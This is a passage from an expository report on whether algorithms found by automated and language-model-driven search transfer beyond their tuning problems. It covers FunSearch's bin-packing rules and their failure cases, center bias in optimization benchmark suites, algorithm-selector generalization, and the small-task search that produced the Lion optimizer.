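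## A different mix of the same problem: the evolved bin-packing rules

Several teams have tested the same few evolved bin-packing rules, and some are simple enough to work through by hand, so bin packing allows a close look at what happens when the later problems come from a different mix.

### Online bin packing and what the searches saw

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of a fixed capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The two usual baselines are First Fit, which puts an item into the earliest-opened bin with room for it, and Best Fit, which puts it into the fullest bin with room. Suppose each bin holds 150 units, the first bin has 90 units free and the second has 60. An item of size 45 goes into the first bin under First Fit and into the second under Best Fit. Neither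 heuristic uses information about which sizes are likely to come next.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) used FunSearch to look for a better packing rule. A fixed program applied a scoring function to every bin, including unused ones, and put the item into the bin with the highest score. FunSearch could change only the scoring function. It started from Best Fit and generated on the order of a million candidates.

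The search ran separately on two kinds of problem. The first kind had 20 problems, each with 120 items and bins that held 150. Item sizes were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 20 to 100. The second kind had five problems, each with 5,000 items and bins that held 100. Item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, here a bell-like curve with an average of about 40 and roughly 8% of items smaller than 20. *Evolution of Heuristics* also searched on five Weibull problems, and later systems such as *X-evolve* (2025) still report results on both kinds.

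FunSearch's rules for the uniform and Weibull distributions both kept their advantage over Best Fit on new test problems and increased it on larger ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured waste as the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound on the minimum number needed. The best uniform-distribution rule wasted 5.30% on problems with 120 items, against 5.81% for Best Fit, and 2.47% against 4.94% on problems with 1,000 items. The Weibull rule wasted 0.68% against Best Fit's 3.98% with 5,000 items, and 0.03% against 3.79% with 100,000.

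### How the uniform-distribution rule works

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) prints the code of the uniform-distribution rule. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, call it FS1, and Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, call it c12. The score of a bin depends only on the gap, which is the space that would remain after the item goes in:

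| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

If several bins tie, the item goes into the earliest one. On the tuning problems an unused bin always has a gap of at least 50, so it scores 0.99 and beats any bin with a gap of 8 to 21. The rule therefore picks the bin with the tightest fit if that leaves a gap of 7 or less. Otherwise, it uses First Fit among the bins that would keep at least 22 units free, which may mean opening a new one. Herrmann and Pallez point out that deleting five of the code's ten conditions would not change any decision. They also wrote a smoothed version of this two-step rule, which used as many bins as the original on 68.8% of their test problems and differed by one bin on the rest.

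The rule works because no item in this mix is smaller than 20, so a gap of 1 to 19 can never be filled, and a gap of 20 or 21 can take only an item of size 20 or 21. In the earlier example, the second bin has 60 units free. Best Fit puts the item of size 45 there and wastes 15 units. FS1 puts it into the first bin and keeps the 60 units for an item of size 53 to 60, which would waste at most 7. Eight of the 81 possible sizes are in that range, so about one item in ten qualifies.

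The rule leaves space in bins until an item fits it well, so some bins still have unfilled space when the items run out. This wasted space matters less as the number of items grows. Herrmann and Pallez found that, on average, the rule used more bins than Best Fit when there were fewer than about 90 items, and 2.0% fewer when there were 500. It was tuned on problems with 120 items each, just above the point where it starts to beat Best Fit. Moving to 1,000 items therefore favored the rule, but a similarly large move toward fewer items would have made it worse than Best Fit.

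### Items that break the rule

Suppose every item has size 10 and every bin has capacity 150. Best Fit packs 15 items into each bin. FS1 packs only 12, which leaves a gap of 30. A thirteenth item would reduce the gap to 20, which scores 0.98, while an unused bin scores 0.99, so FS1 opens a new bin. For 1,200 items, FS1 uses 100 bins and Best Fit uses 80. A gap of 20 would have been useless on the tuning problems, but here it has room for two more items.

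FS1 can do badly even when the item sizes are within the tuning range. If every item has size 70, two fit into a bin with 10 units to spare. FS1 never places an item where it would leave a gap of 10, so it gives every item its own bin and uses twice as many bins as Best Fit. Leaving the space open helps in the original mix, because an item of size 73 to 80 will probably arrive to fill it, but no such item arrives when every item has size 70.

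FS1 also behaves differently when sizes are recorded in millimeters instead of centimeters, whereas Best Fit produces the same packing. The change multiplies every size by ten. If the bins now hold 1,500 and the items run from 200 to 1,000, a wasted gap that used to be 15 becomes 150. FS1 accepts that gap because it is far above the rule's threshold of 21. FS1 then behaves like First Fit, except that it still gives priority to nearly exact fits.

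### The Weibull rules with other bins and fewer items

FunSearch's Weibull rule, which Sim and colleagues call FSW, is much harder to follow. For a bin of capacity $c$ with $b$ units free and an item of size $s$, it starts with

$$f(s,b) = \frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + \left(\frac{b}{s}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

It keeps this score for a bin the item fits exactly and reverses the sign for every other bin with room. Then it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

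Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the effect of that last step from the code, so they ran the rule on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of Worst Fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. They found that FSW roughly uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise uses the emptiest bin if that would leave a gap of more than about 20, and otherwise opens a new bin. The threshold of 20 is not written in the code but results from the formula and the particular sizes it is applied to. Doubling the capacity and all the sizes doubles the first term of the formula but hardly changes the second, so the balance between them shifts.

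*Evolution of Heuristics* tested this rule and its own, called EoH, on Weibull problems with different capacities and numbers of items. The last two columns of this table give the gain over Best Fit as a share of the gain on fresh problems with the tuning capacity and size:

| Capacity | Items | Best Fit | FSW | EoH | FSW's gain kept | EoH's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 (as in tuning) | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% | | |
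| 100 | 1,000 | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% | 33% | 80% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.09% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 115% | 106% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% | −69% | 72% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 3.91% | 1.47% | 0.78% | 74% | 95% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 3.95% | 0.74% | 0.61% | 98% | 102% |

Best Fit's waste hardly depends on the capacity here, which suggests that the item sizes grew in proportion to the bins. If so, the problems with capacity 500 are much the same as the others, but in finer units. This change still made FSW worse than Best Fit with 1,000 items. EoH and FSW were equally good on the tuning mix, so their scores there did not indicate that only EoH would still work well after the change.

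The EoH formula may explain this. Unless the fit is nearly exact, its main term is $s\sqrt{g}/(s+g)$, where $s$ is the item's size and $g$ is the gap left after placing it. For a given item, this term is largest when $g = s$, so the rule tends to leave room for one more item of the same size. That target gap grows with item size, unlike a fixed threshold of 21.

Each row of the table is based on only five problems, all with item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution. The results therefore give little evidence of how EoH would do on a different kind of mix.

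### Ten heuristics on twelve datasets

Sim and colleagues ran a much broader test of five evolved rules and five simple heuristics, using 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million. Many of the problems came from research on offline packing, where the solver sees all the items in advance, so they shuffled the items in those problems. They left out the standard datasets that matched the uniform rules' tuning problems.

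Best Fit came first overall and was the best or joint best heuristic on ten of the 12 datasets. FS1 came second. FSW was last on every dataset and used 113.21% more bins than the lower bound on average, against 5.85% for Best Fit, so it needed more than twice the minimum. It matched the best result on just one of the 6,064 problems. (The lower bound here is the total size of the items divided by the capacity, which is looser than the one used for FunSearch, so the percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable.)

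FS1's code suggests that its second place is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. In nine of the 12 datasets, the bins hold at least 1,000 units, so gaps of 21 or less are uncommon in many of the problems. FS1's special thresholds then rarely apply and do little harm, and it mostly behaves like First Fit, a reasonable heuristic for many mixes. It did do somewhat better than First Fit. On the problems it didn't win, FS1 came within 1% of the winner 30% of the time, compared with 20% for First Fit and 40% for Best Fit on the problems they didn't win.

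A second uniform-distribution rule, FS2, was the outright winner on Scholl 1, a dataset of 720 problems similar to those used to tune the rule. According to *Bin Packing Problem Instances*, a description of the data from Edinburgh Napier University, Scholl 1 consists of 36 groups of 20 problems, with bin capacities of 100, 120 or 150 and item sizes from 1, 20 or 30 up to 100. Four of the groups, or 80 problems, have exactly the capacity and range of sizes used to tune FS2.

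The order lower down is less certain. The text of *Beyond the Hype* puts both FS2 and EoH in eighth place. It also ranks EoC, a rule from a version of Evolution of Heuristics that evolves only code, fourth overall and first on a Weibull dataset with a million items per problem. In *Evolution of Heuristics*, EoC performed very badly away from its tuning size, with 148.63% excess bins at 1,000 items and 24.55% at 10,000. Sim and colleagues note the conflict but don't explain it, so the ranks of EoC and EoH are less reliable than those of Best Fit and FSW.

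Evolved packing rules had the same weakness before language models were used to write them. In *Relating Training Instances to Automatic Design of Algorithms for Bin Packing*, Brownlee, Woodward and Veerapen (2018) used genetic programming, which builds formulas by mutating and recombining simpler ones. They evolved 30 rules on each of 30 training sets and tried every rule on 3,581 problems. At least one evolved rule beat Best Fit on about 1,200 of these. Even the rules from the most widely useful training set matched the best-known packing on only about a tenth of those 1,200, on average. With another training set, 95% of the successes were on the training problems themselves.

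### The case for specialists

People who want tailored algorithms can reasonably object that this is the wrong test. FunSearch's rules were meant to exploit a particular mix, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected "automatically tailored algorithms" to become common practice. If a warehouse's items always range evenly from 20 to 100, it doesn't matter that its packing rule would fail on items of size 10. The gain is large and repeatable on the mix a rule was evolved for. The researchers ran the Weibull search ten times on problems with 5,000 items and tested the resulting rules on problems with 10,000. All ten rules beat both baselines, wasting 0.44% on average, compared with 3.90% for Best Fit.

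Their claim that FS1 "generalizes" was also about the number of items, and it holds for the sizes they tested. They excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because these might have worked only at the tuning size.

The uniform rules can also cope with unfavorable orderings of items in a familiar size range. Sim and colleagues used an evolutionary search to construct problems on which one heuristic beat the other nine, with item sizes between 20 and 100. They produced 100 problems for each heuristic except Next Fit, a crude method for which they found none. They tried each heuristic on the 800 problems made for the others. FS2 came within 2% of the winner on 78% of them and FS1 on 77%, compared with 53% for Best Fit. FSW came within 10% on only 6%. Each problem was designed to favor a rival heuristic, so the results of FS1 and FS2 are good evidence that they transfer to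 new orderings, as long as the range of sizes stays the same.

Evolved rules for other tasks have worked despite larger changes. *Evolution of Heuristics* used cities at random positions to search for a route-planning rule, then tested the rule on standard problems with other layouts. On the six problems the paper highlights, the rule's routes were at most 0.42% longer than the best known. POMO, a neural network trained on random layouts, did well on some of the six, but on one its route was 13.72% longer than the best known. The evolved rule does less than a packing rule, because it only adjusts the distances used by an ordinary local search, which still finds the routes. That probably limits the damage from a poorly suited rule. FSW, by contrast, makes every packing decision, and an item can't be moved afterwards.

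The argument for specialists depends on knowing that the mix will stay the same, which Best Fit doesn't assume. In these studies, a gain over Best Fit comes partly from knowing the distribution in advance. If the distribution changes, that advantage disappears or becomes a disadvantage.

### Transfer of the code and transfer of the idea

When the mix changes, the natural remedy is to keep the evolved code and retune its numbers. Sim and colleagues tried this first on the original distributions, using irace with 5,000 evaluations on five new problems per rule. For most of the rules the results barely changed. For FS1, which has 20 adjustable constants, they were bad. The table gives the excess bins on the four standard datasets with its original mix:

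| | 120 items | 250 items | 500 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% |
| FS1, original constants | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% |
| FS1, retuned constants | 5.71% | 6.06% | 5.54% | 5.16% |

After retuning, a fifth of the gain remained at 120 items and none at 250. On the two larger sizes, the retuned version was worse than Best Fit. Across the 12 broader datasets, however, retuning increased FS1's waste by only 2.5%, and Sim and colleagues describe the evolved rules as generally robust. FS1 had no advantage over Best Fit on those datasets before retuning, so that average doesn't reflect the lost gain.

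Overtuning to the five problems could explain this, or the search may have been too short to match the original constants. Five problems provide little information for tuning. If each had 120 items, as in the original search, the five together need at least 240 bins, so FS1's original advantage of half a percentage point is about one bin. On the 20 problems FunSearch used, the same advantage is about five bins.

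Herrmann and Pallez kept the idea and threw away the code. Their rule has two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

1. If the item fits into some bin with a gap of at most $a$, use the bin with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, choose among the open bins that would keep a gap of at least about $b$, using First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

On the uniform mix, the version with First Fit, $a = 5$ and $b = 24$ used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 and 2.71% fewer than Best Fit. On the Weibull mix, the version with Worst Fit, $a = 1$ and $b = 21$ used 0.12% fewer than FSW, 0.15% fewer than EoH and 3.39% fewer than Best Fit. The margins over FSW and EoH are so small that they are best treated as ties. But finding good values of $a$ and $b$ takes only minutes on a laptop, and many pairs work about equally well.

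Herrmann and Pallez then changed the parameters of the uniform and Weibull distributions and chose new values of $a$ and $b$ for each mix. The best version of their rule beat every baseline and every evolved rule on all the distributions they tried. On one Weibull mix with larger items, FSW did so badly that its results didn't fit on the chart. The comparison is uneven because the evolved rules kept their old constants. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their rule would be just as specialized with $a$ and $b$ fixed. So the rule's design worked on the other mixes, provided someone had a sample of each new mix from which to reset $a$ and $b$.

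The idea works only when the mix has few small items, so that small gaps really are useless, and enough items for the waiting to help. Herrmann and Pallez cite a 1984 result by Jon Bentley and colleagues that First Fit and Best Fit are already close to optimal for many items with sizes spread evenly from zero up to at most half the capacity, so no rule can gain much there. Resetting the numbers also matters more than their analysis suggests. They put the possible loss at a factor of $c/(c-b)$, which is 1.19 for $c = 150$ and $b = 24$. But with $a = 5$ and $b = 24$, their rule also gives every item of size 70 its own bin even though two would fit, which is a factor of 2. They tested the rule only on uniform and Weibull distributions, in what they call a limited exploration, and not on anything like the 12 datasets where FSW failed.

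How much credit the search deserves for the idea is debatable. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that several of their rules used the fullest bin only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise left more space. Herrmann and Pallez turned that observation into something reusable, but for FSW they needed black-box experiments. They doubt that the result is a mathematical discovery, since they found no earlier work on these particular mixes and suspect that nobody had thought them important. They also concede that knowing in advance that something could beat Best Fit may have helped.

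## Test suites for numerical optimization: when rankings change with the suite

The evolved packing rules relied on a range of item sizes that anyone could look up. Test problems in numerical optimization also share regularities, but these are easier to overlook, and much of the apparent lead of many published algorithms comes from one of them.

### What the standard suites contain

A numerical optimization problem asks for the values of $d$ variables that make a function $f(x)$ as small as possible. Each variable usually has a lower and an upper limit, so the search space is a box. In the black-box version, the algorithm starts with no information about the function except the box. It submits a point $x$, receives $f(x)$, and repeats this until its budget of evaluations runs out. Designing a stiffer concrete roof is one such problem, where each evaluation is a structural simulation of a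 candidate shape.

Simulations are slow, so researchers mostly compare algorithms on formulas. The standard suite is BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking), which is part of a software platform called COCO. It has 24 functions, each defined for any number of variables, in five groups:

- separable functions, which an algorithm can minimize one variable at a time
- functions that are somewhat steeper in some directions than in others
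- functions with a single valley that is far steeper in some directions than in others
- functions with many valleys and an overall slope toward the best one
- functions with many valleys and little overall pattern

The other main source is the series of competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). Both suites make many problems out of one basic function by moving and turning it. Sroka and Wierzchoń (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark*, give the formula for the 2017 competition:

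$$F_i(x) = f_i\big(M_i(x - o_i)\big) + F_i^*.$$

Here $f_i$ is the basic function, the vector $o_i$ shifts the optimum, the matrix $M_i$ rotates the function, and $F_i^*$ is a constant added to every value.

Rotation makes the variables depend on each other. An algorithm that adjusts one variable at a time minimizes $f(z) = z_1^2 + 100z_2^2$ in two steps. After a 45-degree rotation, the function becomes $50.5u^2 - 99uv + 50.5v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the distances from the optimum along the two axes. The best $u$ for a given $v$ is then $0.98v$, so each step removes only about 2% of the remaining distance, and getting 100 times closer takes about 230 steps.

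Shifting and rotating the 24 BBOB functions can produce any number of problems, but every version of a function keeps its shape. A search that uses only BBOB problems therefore covers at most 24 shapes.

An older set of classic functions has cruder regularities. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) lists 13 of these functions. Eight have their optimum exactly at the center of the search space, four have it very close to the center, and one has it far away. In each of the 13, the optimum's coordinates are all equal.

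### Center bias

Suppose an algorithm ignores the function values it receives and halves every coordinate at each step. On the sphere function, $\sum_i x_i^2$, with 30 variables between −100 and 100, it gets from a corner of the box to within $10^{-8}$ of the minimum value in 23 steps. If the optimum moves to 20 in every coordinate, the algorithm still converges to the center, where the function's value is now $30 \times 20^2 = 12{,}000$. Real methods with this flaw, called center bias, also use function values to guide their search, which makes the flaw harder to spot.

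Jakub Kůdela brought the defect to wide attention in 2022 with an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to his employer, Brno University of Technology, he had noticed it a year earlier while comparing evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection. Researchers had already exposed the defect in the popular Grey Wolf Optimizer in 2019, and in 2022 they found it in nine more methods.

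The 2023 follow-up tested 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022. Kůdela ran each method 20 times on the 13 classic functions with 30 variables, then moved every function by 10% of the width of the box and ran the method again. A small move should make little difference. He divided the average error after the move by the error before it, counting any error below $10^{-8}$ as $10^{-8}$, and took the geometric mean over the 13 functions. He classed a method as center-biased if the result was above 10.

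By this measure 47 of the 90 methods were center-biased. The earliest dated from 2012, and most of the recent methods had the problem. The results for the Rastrigin function, which has a regular grid of valleys, show what center bias does to a comparison:

| Method | Error, optimum at the center | Error after the move | Ratio over all 13 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential Evolution (1997) | 398 | 398 | 0.97 |
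| LSHADE | 10.8 | 11.0 | 1.03 |
| Runge Kutta Optimizer (2021) | below $10^{-8}$ | 29.9 | 74,000 |

Differential Evolution makes new candidates by adding differences between existing ones, and LSHADE is a refined version that adjusts its own settings. The Runge Kutta Optimizer beats LSHADE by 10.8 points on the original function but trails it by 18.9 on the moved one, a retained gain of −175%.

A high ratio means that a method's results on the classic functions are inflated, but the method may still work. The Runge Kutta Optimizer beat plain Differential Evolution on the moved Rastrigin function. Its error on the moved sphere function was about one millionth, which is good enough for most purposes, even though its ratio was 130. Three of the 47 methods were only just over the threshold, with ratios between 10.9 and 12.8.

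Center bias arose without automated search. People designed and published methods that did well on the same few functions, which selected for the flaw. An automated search scored on those functions could find it too, since the halving rule is a single line of code.

Later work helped separate the effect of the shift from other causes. Sroka and Wierzchoń switched the shift, the rotation and the added constant on and off in all eight combinations, on 29 of the CEC 2017 functions. They tested a variant of the Marine Predators Algorithm, one of Kůdela's 47. The shift generally made its results worse. Rotation alone caused no systematic decline, and the constant made little difference. They note that the organizers of the 2021 CEC competition had dropped some of the unshifted problems because a central optimum can favor algorithms that tend to move toward zero.

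A small loss after a shift does not prove center bias, however. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) tested versions of CMA-ES, a leading method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and adapts its shape as it goes. On at least some of the functions, versions did best when the optimum was central, whatever their bias, even if it was toward the edges of the box.

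*Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (Ambrosini, 2026) reports the largest reversal. Ambrosini compared 11 methods with a budget of 1,200 evaluations. Harris hawks optimization came first on the usual 30-variable functions, with an average rank of 1.6. After he randomly shifted and rotated the functions, it came last on every one, and its median error on Rastrigin rose from 10.5 to 339. A tool that chooses among several algorithms during a run, including Harris hawks, also did worse, with its average rank going from 2.5 to 9.9.

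Removing the center bias from the suite did not make its ranking a reliable guide to practice. MERLIN, Ambrosini's own extension of CMA-ES, had the best median on all seven shifted and rotated functions with 30 variables. He then tried the same 11 methods on a building design problem with 22 variables, scoring them separately on energy use, overheating and daylight. MERLIN came eighth on energy use and overheating and ninth on daylight. A version of Differential Evolution that had never placed higher than fifth on the seven functions was best on energy use and daylight. Ambrosini thinks this is likely because four of the design choices were yes-or-no and each goal depended mostly on a few variables, which made the problem nearly separable.

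### Choosing an algorithm from a problem's features

If the best algorithm depends on the problem, a program could learn to choose one for each problem. An algorithm selector evaluates the function at a sample of points, computes numerical features from the results (such as how the values are distributed), and predicts which algorithm will do best. The natural baseline is to always pick the algorithm with the best average on the training problems, since a selector that can't beat this has learned nothing useful about individual problems.

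Algorithm selectors have rarely beaten the baseline outside their training suite. In *A cross-benchmark examination of feature-based algorithm selector generalization*, Cenikj, Petelin and Eftimov trained selectors on one of four suites and tested them on another. When the same algorithm was best on both suites and the algorithms performed similarly on each, the selectors did no better than the baseline. Some problems had similar features but suited different algorithms, so the features did not capture everything that determines which algorithm suits a problem. In *Landscape Features in Single-Objective Continuous Optimization*, Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues (2025) compared older features with newer ones based on neural networks and topology, and none generalized well to unseen problems.

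Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, added two sets of practical problems, 400 robot movements and 400 drone routes, to BBOB and 47 CEC functions. Each selector chose among eight algorithms and was scored from 0 (always the worst choice) to 1 (always the best). The baseline always used the algorithm with the best average on the training set. On problems with six variables, selectors trained on one set mostly did no better than the baseline on the others. The main exception was a selector trained on CEC functions, which beat the baseline on drone routes by as much as 0.8. A gain that large is possible only where the baseline scores 0.2 or less, so the algorithm with the best average on CEC must have been close to the worst choice for those routes.

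With more variables, selectors also beat the baseline on other pairs of suites. Those trained on robot movements, for instance, beat it by about 0.1 to 0.2 at 24 and 30 variables. But a few scattered successes are weak evidence among 360 comparisons (12 pairs of different suites, five problem sizes and six ways of computing the features). Size also mattered within the robot problems, where the algorithm that was far ahead with six variables lost its lead with 12.

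When the researchers merged all four sets for training, every selector beat the baseline. The test problems were new but came from the same four sources, so this result doesn't show how the selectors would perform on problems from a fifth. In experiments by Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues, models that predict an algorithm's performance tended to carry over from one suite to another when the two suites' features had statistically similar distributions. Comparing those distributions therefore offers a way to guess in advance whether a model will carry over.

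Optimizers that learn their search strategy from training problems have had similar trouble. In *MetaBox-v2* (2025), several of them learned on BBOB functions with 10 variables and then faced noisy functions with 30 variables, protein problems, drone routes and hyperparameter tuning. Differential Evolution and a relative of LSHADE held up across these tests, while the learned optimizers did worse than their BBOB results had suggested. The optimizer in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) learned from control tasks and failed in the other direction. On five BBOB functions, it was competitive only where there was a single valley. Training on BBOB runs instead closed most of the gap, but adding a wide range of smooth and rugged problems to its training still did not help on Rastrigin. (Optimizers that train neural networks belong to the next section.)

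### Optimizers written by language models

LLaMEA, a system by Niki van Stein and Thomas Bäck, has a language model write and revise complete optimization algorithms, whereas FunSearch changed only a scoring function. *BLADE* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for such systems. Its main test uses blends of BBOB functions. Their optima are placed at random, partly because a language model may have memorized facts about the standard functions.

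Van Stein and colleagues ran five versions of LLaMEA, each limited to 100 candidate algorithms per run, on 20 blended test functions with five variables. They then tested the best algorithm from each version on 50 other blends. The best of these, from the version that sometimes asked the language model to simplify the code, beat CMA-ES overall in head-to-head comparisons. New blends are a harder test than new shifts because the shape of the function changes as well. But the functions being blended, the number of variables and the evaluation budget stayed the same, and the researchers cite evidence that such blends may not be diverse enough.

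Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, ran a larger study with a weaker test of transfer. Their method, BAG, gives the language model the code of good existing optimizers to improve on. It searches separately for each function, scoring candidates on five instances, then runs the final algorithm on 20 unseen instances. On BBOB, these instances are shifted and rotated copies of the same function with the same number of variables. Success on the unseen instances shows that the algorithm doesn't just rely on where the optimum was in the five tuning instances, but it is no evidence about a different function.

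Within that limit, BAG had more significant wins than losses on the unseen instances in 35 of 36 comparisons, one for each combination of six rival systems, three language models and two suites (BBOB and a set of problems with yes-or-no variables). The researchers report these tests as wins and losses, so readers cannot calculate a retained gain from them.

The rivals, however, started from random search, while BAG started from strong published code. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared BAG's final algorithms with the five optimizers it had received as examples. On BBOB, BAG was significantly better than the best example on only four to seven of the 24 functions, depending on the language model, and the best example was ahead on more functions than that. This comparison favors the examples, because the researchers picked the best one for each function after seeing the test results.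 Still, much of BAG's strength on BBOB came from the code it was given. In an experiment on six functions, removing the single best example lowered BAG's median score from 1.0 to about 0.4 of the best result.

*LLaMEA-BO* (2025) tested on problems further from those used in its search. The search used instances 1 to 3 of the 24 BBOB functions. The tests used instances 4 to 6 of the same functions, with up to 40 variables, as well as real hyperparameter-tuning tasks. Only the hyperparameter-tuning tasks test the algorithm on problems other than those 24 functions.

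### What a fair test requires

The easiest precaution is to move the optimum to a random place. Kůdela's test moved it by the same amount in every coordinate, so it could miss a method that exploits optima with equal coordinates. BBOB has a milder version of the problem because, according to van Stein and colleagues, its optima don't vary enough in position within the box. A newer suite, SBOX-COST, spreads them over the whole box. Random rotation guards against methods that work only along the axes.

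The comparison also needs good baselines, including random search. *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) tested 294 implementations of optimization algorithms on BBOB, and random search beat more than 30% of them on one function. Rankings also depended on the performance measure. One method was among the top three in 26 of 96 combinations of function and size, which would look good in a paper, but it ranked only 14th by its average shortfall from the best method.

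Every method should get the same number of evaluations, including any it spends on side searches. Ambrosini calculates that two uncounted evaluations per round would have given a method about 10% more budget. Rankings at several budgets are more informative than a single ranking at the end. On his building problem, the method that led halfway through had lost its lead by the end.

These precautions make a comparison fair within one suite. To show that an optimizer works in general, researchers need to test it on problems from another source, preferably practical ones, that nobody used to design or tune it. *SELECTOR* (2022) found that the conclusion about which of two algorithms is better can change from one established suite to another.

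BBOB's designers chose its 24 functions to cover difficulties that occur in practice, so an algorithm has to handle smooth and rugged, separable and non-separable problems to do well overall. This is a strong argument for using BBOB over the classic functions. But an average over the 24 functions weights them equally, regardless of how often each difficulty occurs in practice. The coverage also has gaps. Cenikj and colleagues cite an analysis in which car-crash design problems had features quite unlike those of BBOB.

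BBOB is more useful for showing which difficulties an algorithm handles well. Separable functions are one of its five groups, so an architect might have seen from the results for each group that MERLIN was a poor choice for the building problem. Those results would not have shown how MERLIN would handle the problem's four yes-or-no choices, because every variable in BBOB is continuous.

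## Larger models, new tasks and other machines: methods found for machine learning

The optimizers described so far worked on functions with at most a few dozen variables. Training a neural network is the same kind of problem with millions or billions of variables, called parameters. The function to minimize is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. A search for better training methods scores candidates on small stand-in tasks that take little compute, and users then apply the best one to far larger tasks.

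### When a small task can stand in for a large one

Testing candidate algorithms on small tasks takes far less computing time than testing them at full size. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the search that found an optimizer called Lion. Each candidate trained a tiny network for up to 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses took days on 512 newer chips. One search experiment scored 20,000 to 30,000 candidates. Even at a day each, 20,000 full-size runs would have occupied the 512 chips for about 55 years.

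A stand-in task doesn't have to predict how well a method will do at full size. It only has to put the candidates in the right order, and mainly the best ones, since those are the ones a search has to choose between. The order can change if one method improves faster with size than another. Suppose a network has $N$ million parameters and two training methods reach these losses (the formulas are invented):

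$$L_{\text{old}} = 2.0 + \frac{10}{\sqrt N}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = 2.1 + \frac{8}{\sqrt N}.$$

| Parameters | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| 400 million | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 billion | 2.10 | 2.18 |

Runs at two or three model sizes would show the new method's lead shrinking. More runs at 100 million parameters would not reveal this problem, because the method really is better at that size.

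A good method can also fail at a larger size simply because its settings no longer fit. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared 11 optimizers for language models and found that most settings could stay fixed as models grew, but a few had to change. They modeled the best value of each of those as

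$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta,$$

where $N$ is the model size, $D$ is the amount of training data and the other symbols are constants fitted to smaller runs. For AdamW, the standard optimizer, the formula's settings for a model of 1.2 billion parameters gave a loss within 0.003 of the best that a full search found.

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, argues that an optimizer found on small tasks will work on a large one if the small tasks share its loss geometry, gradient statistics, scale and hardware constraints. Small tasks by definition can't match the scale, and a 20-minute run is unlikely to match all the other conditions, so the best optimizer from the search still has to be tested at larger sizes.

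### How a program search found Lion

Chen and colleagues represented an optimizer as a short program built from 45 mathematical functions. They started the search from AdamW. At each step, the search picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, copied the better one, changed the copy slightly and discarded the oldest. Starting from a good program helped a great deal. The best of two million randomly generated programs was still much worse than AdamW.

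The stand-in tasks were an image classifier with three layers and a language model with two. To see whether the gains carried over, the researchers also scored programs on a task about 500 times larger. After some point in a search, scores on the small task kept rising while scores on the larger one fell. In one run this point came about 15% of the way through the search, and in another about 90%. Half of the 50 runs reached it early. Runs that reached it later tended to produce programs that did better on the larger task.

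This resembles the overtuning in hyperparameter searches, but a larger number of equally small tasks might not have prevented it. To counter it, the researchers tested promising programs from the search on a task ten times larger than the stand-in. Only programs that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger. Even that task was far smaller than the intended uses, which could be 10,000 or more times larger than the stand-in.

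They then simplified the winner by hand. The evolved program included an arcsine and a step that capped large gradients, and removing both did no harm. What remained was Lion. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and let $m_t$ be a running average of past gradients. With learning rate $\eta$, Lion updates the parameters $\theta$ as follows:

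$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t,$$
$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\big),$$
$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t.$$

The default values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The term with $\lambda$, called weight decay, pulls the parameters toward zero. Because Lion uses only the sign of $c_t$, a $c_t$ of 0.001 moves a parameter as far as a $c_t$ of 10. AdamW instead scales each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so it stores a second running average for every parameter. Lion therefore needs less memory than AdamW at any model size.

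In the researchers' own tests, how much Lion improved results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, ViT-B/16 network | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same, with strongly altered training images | 80.12% | 80.77% |
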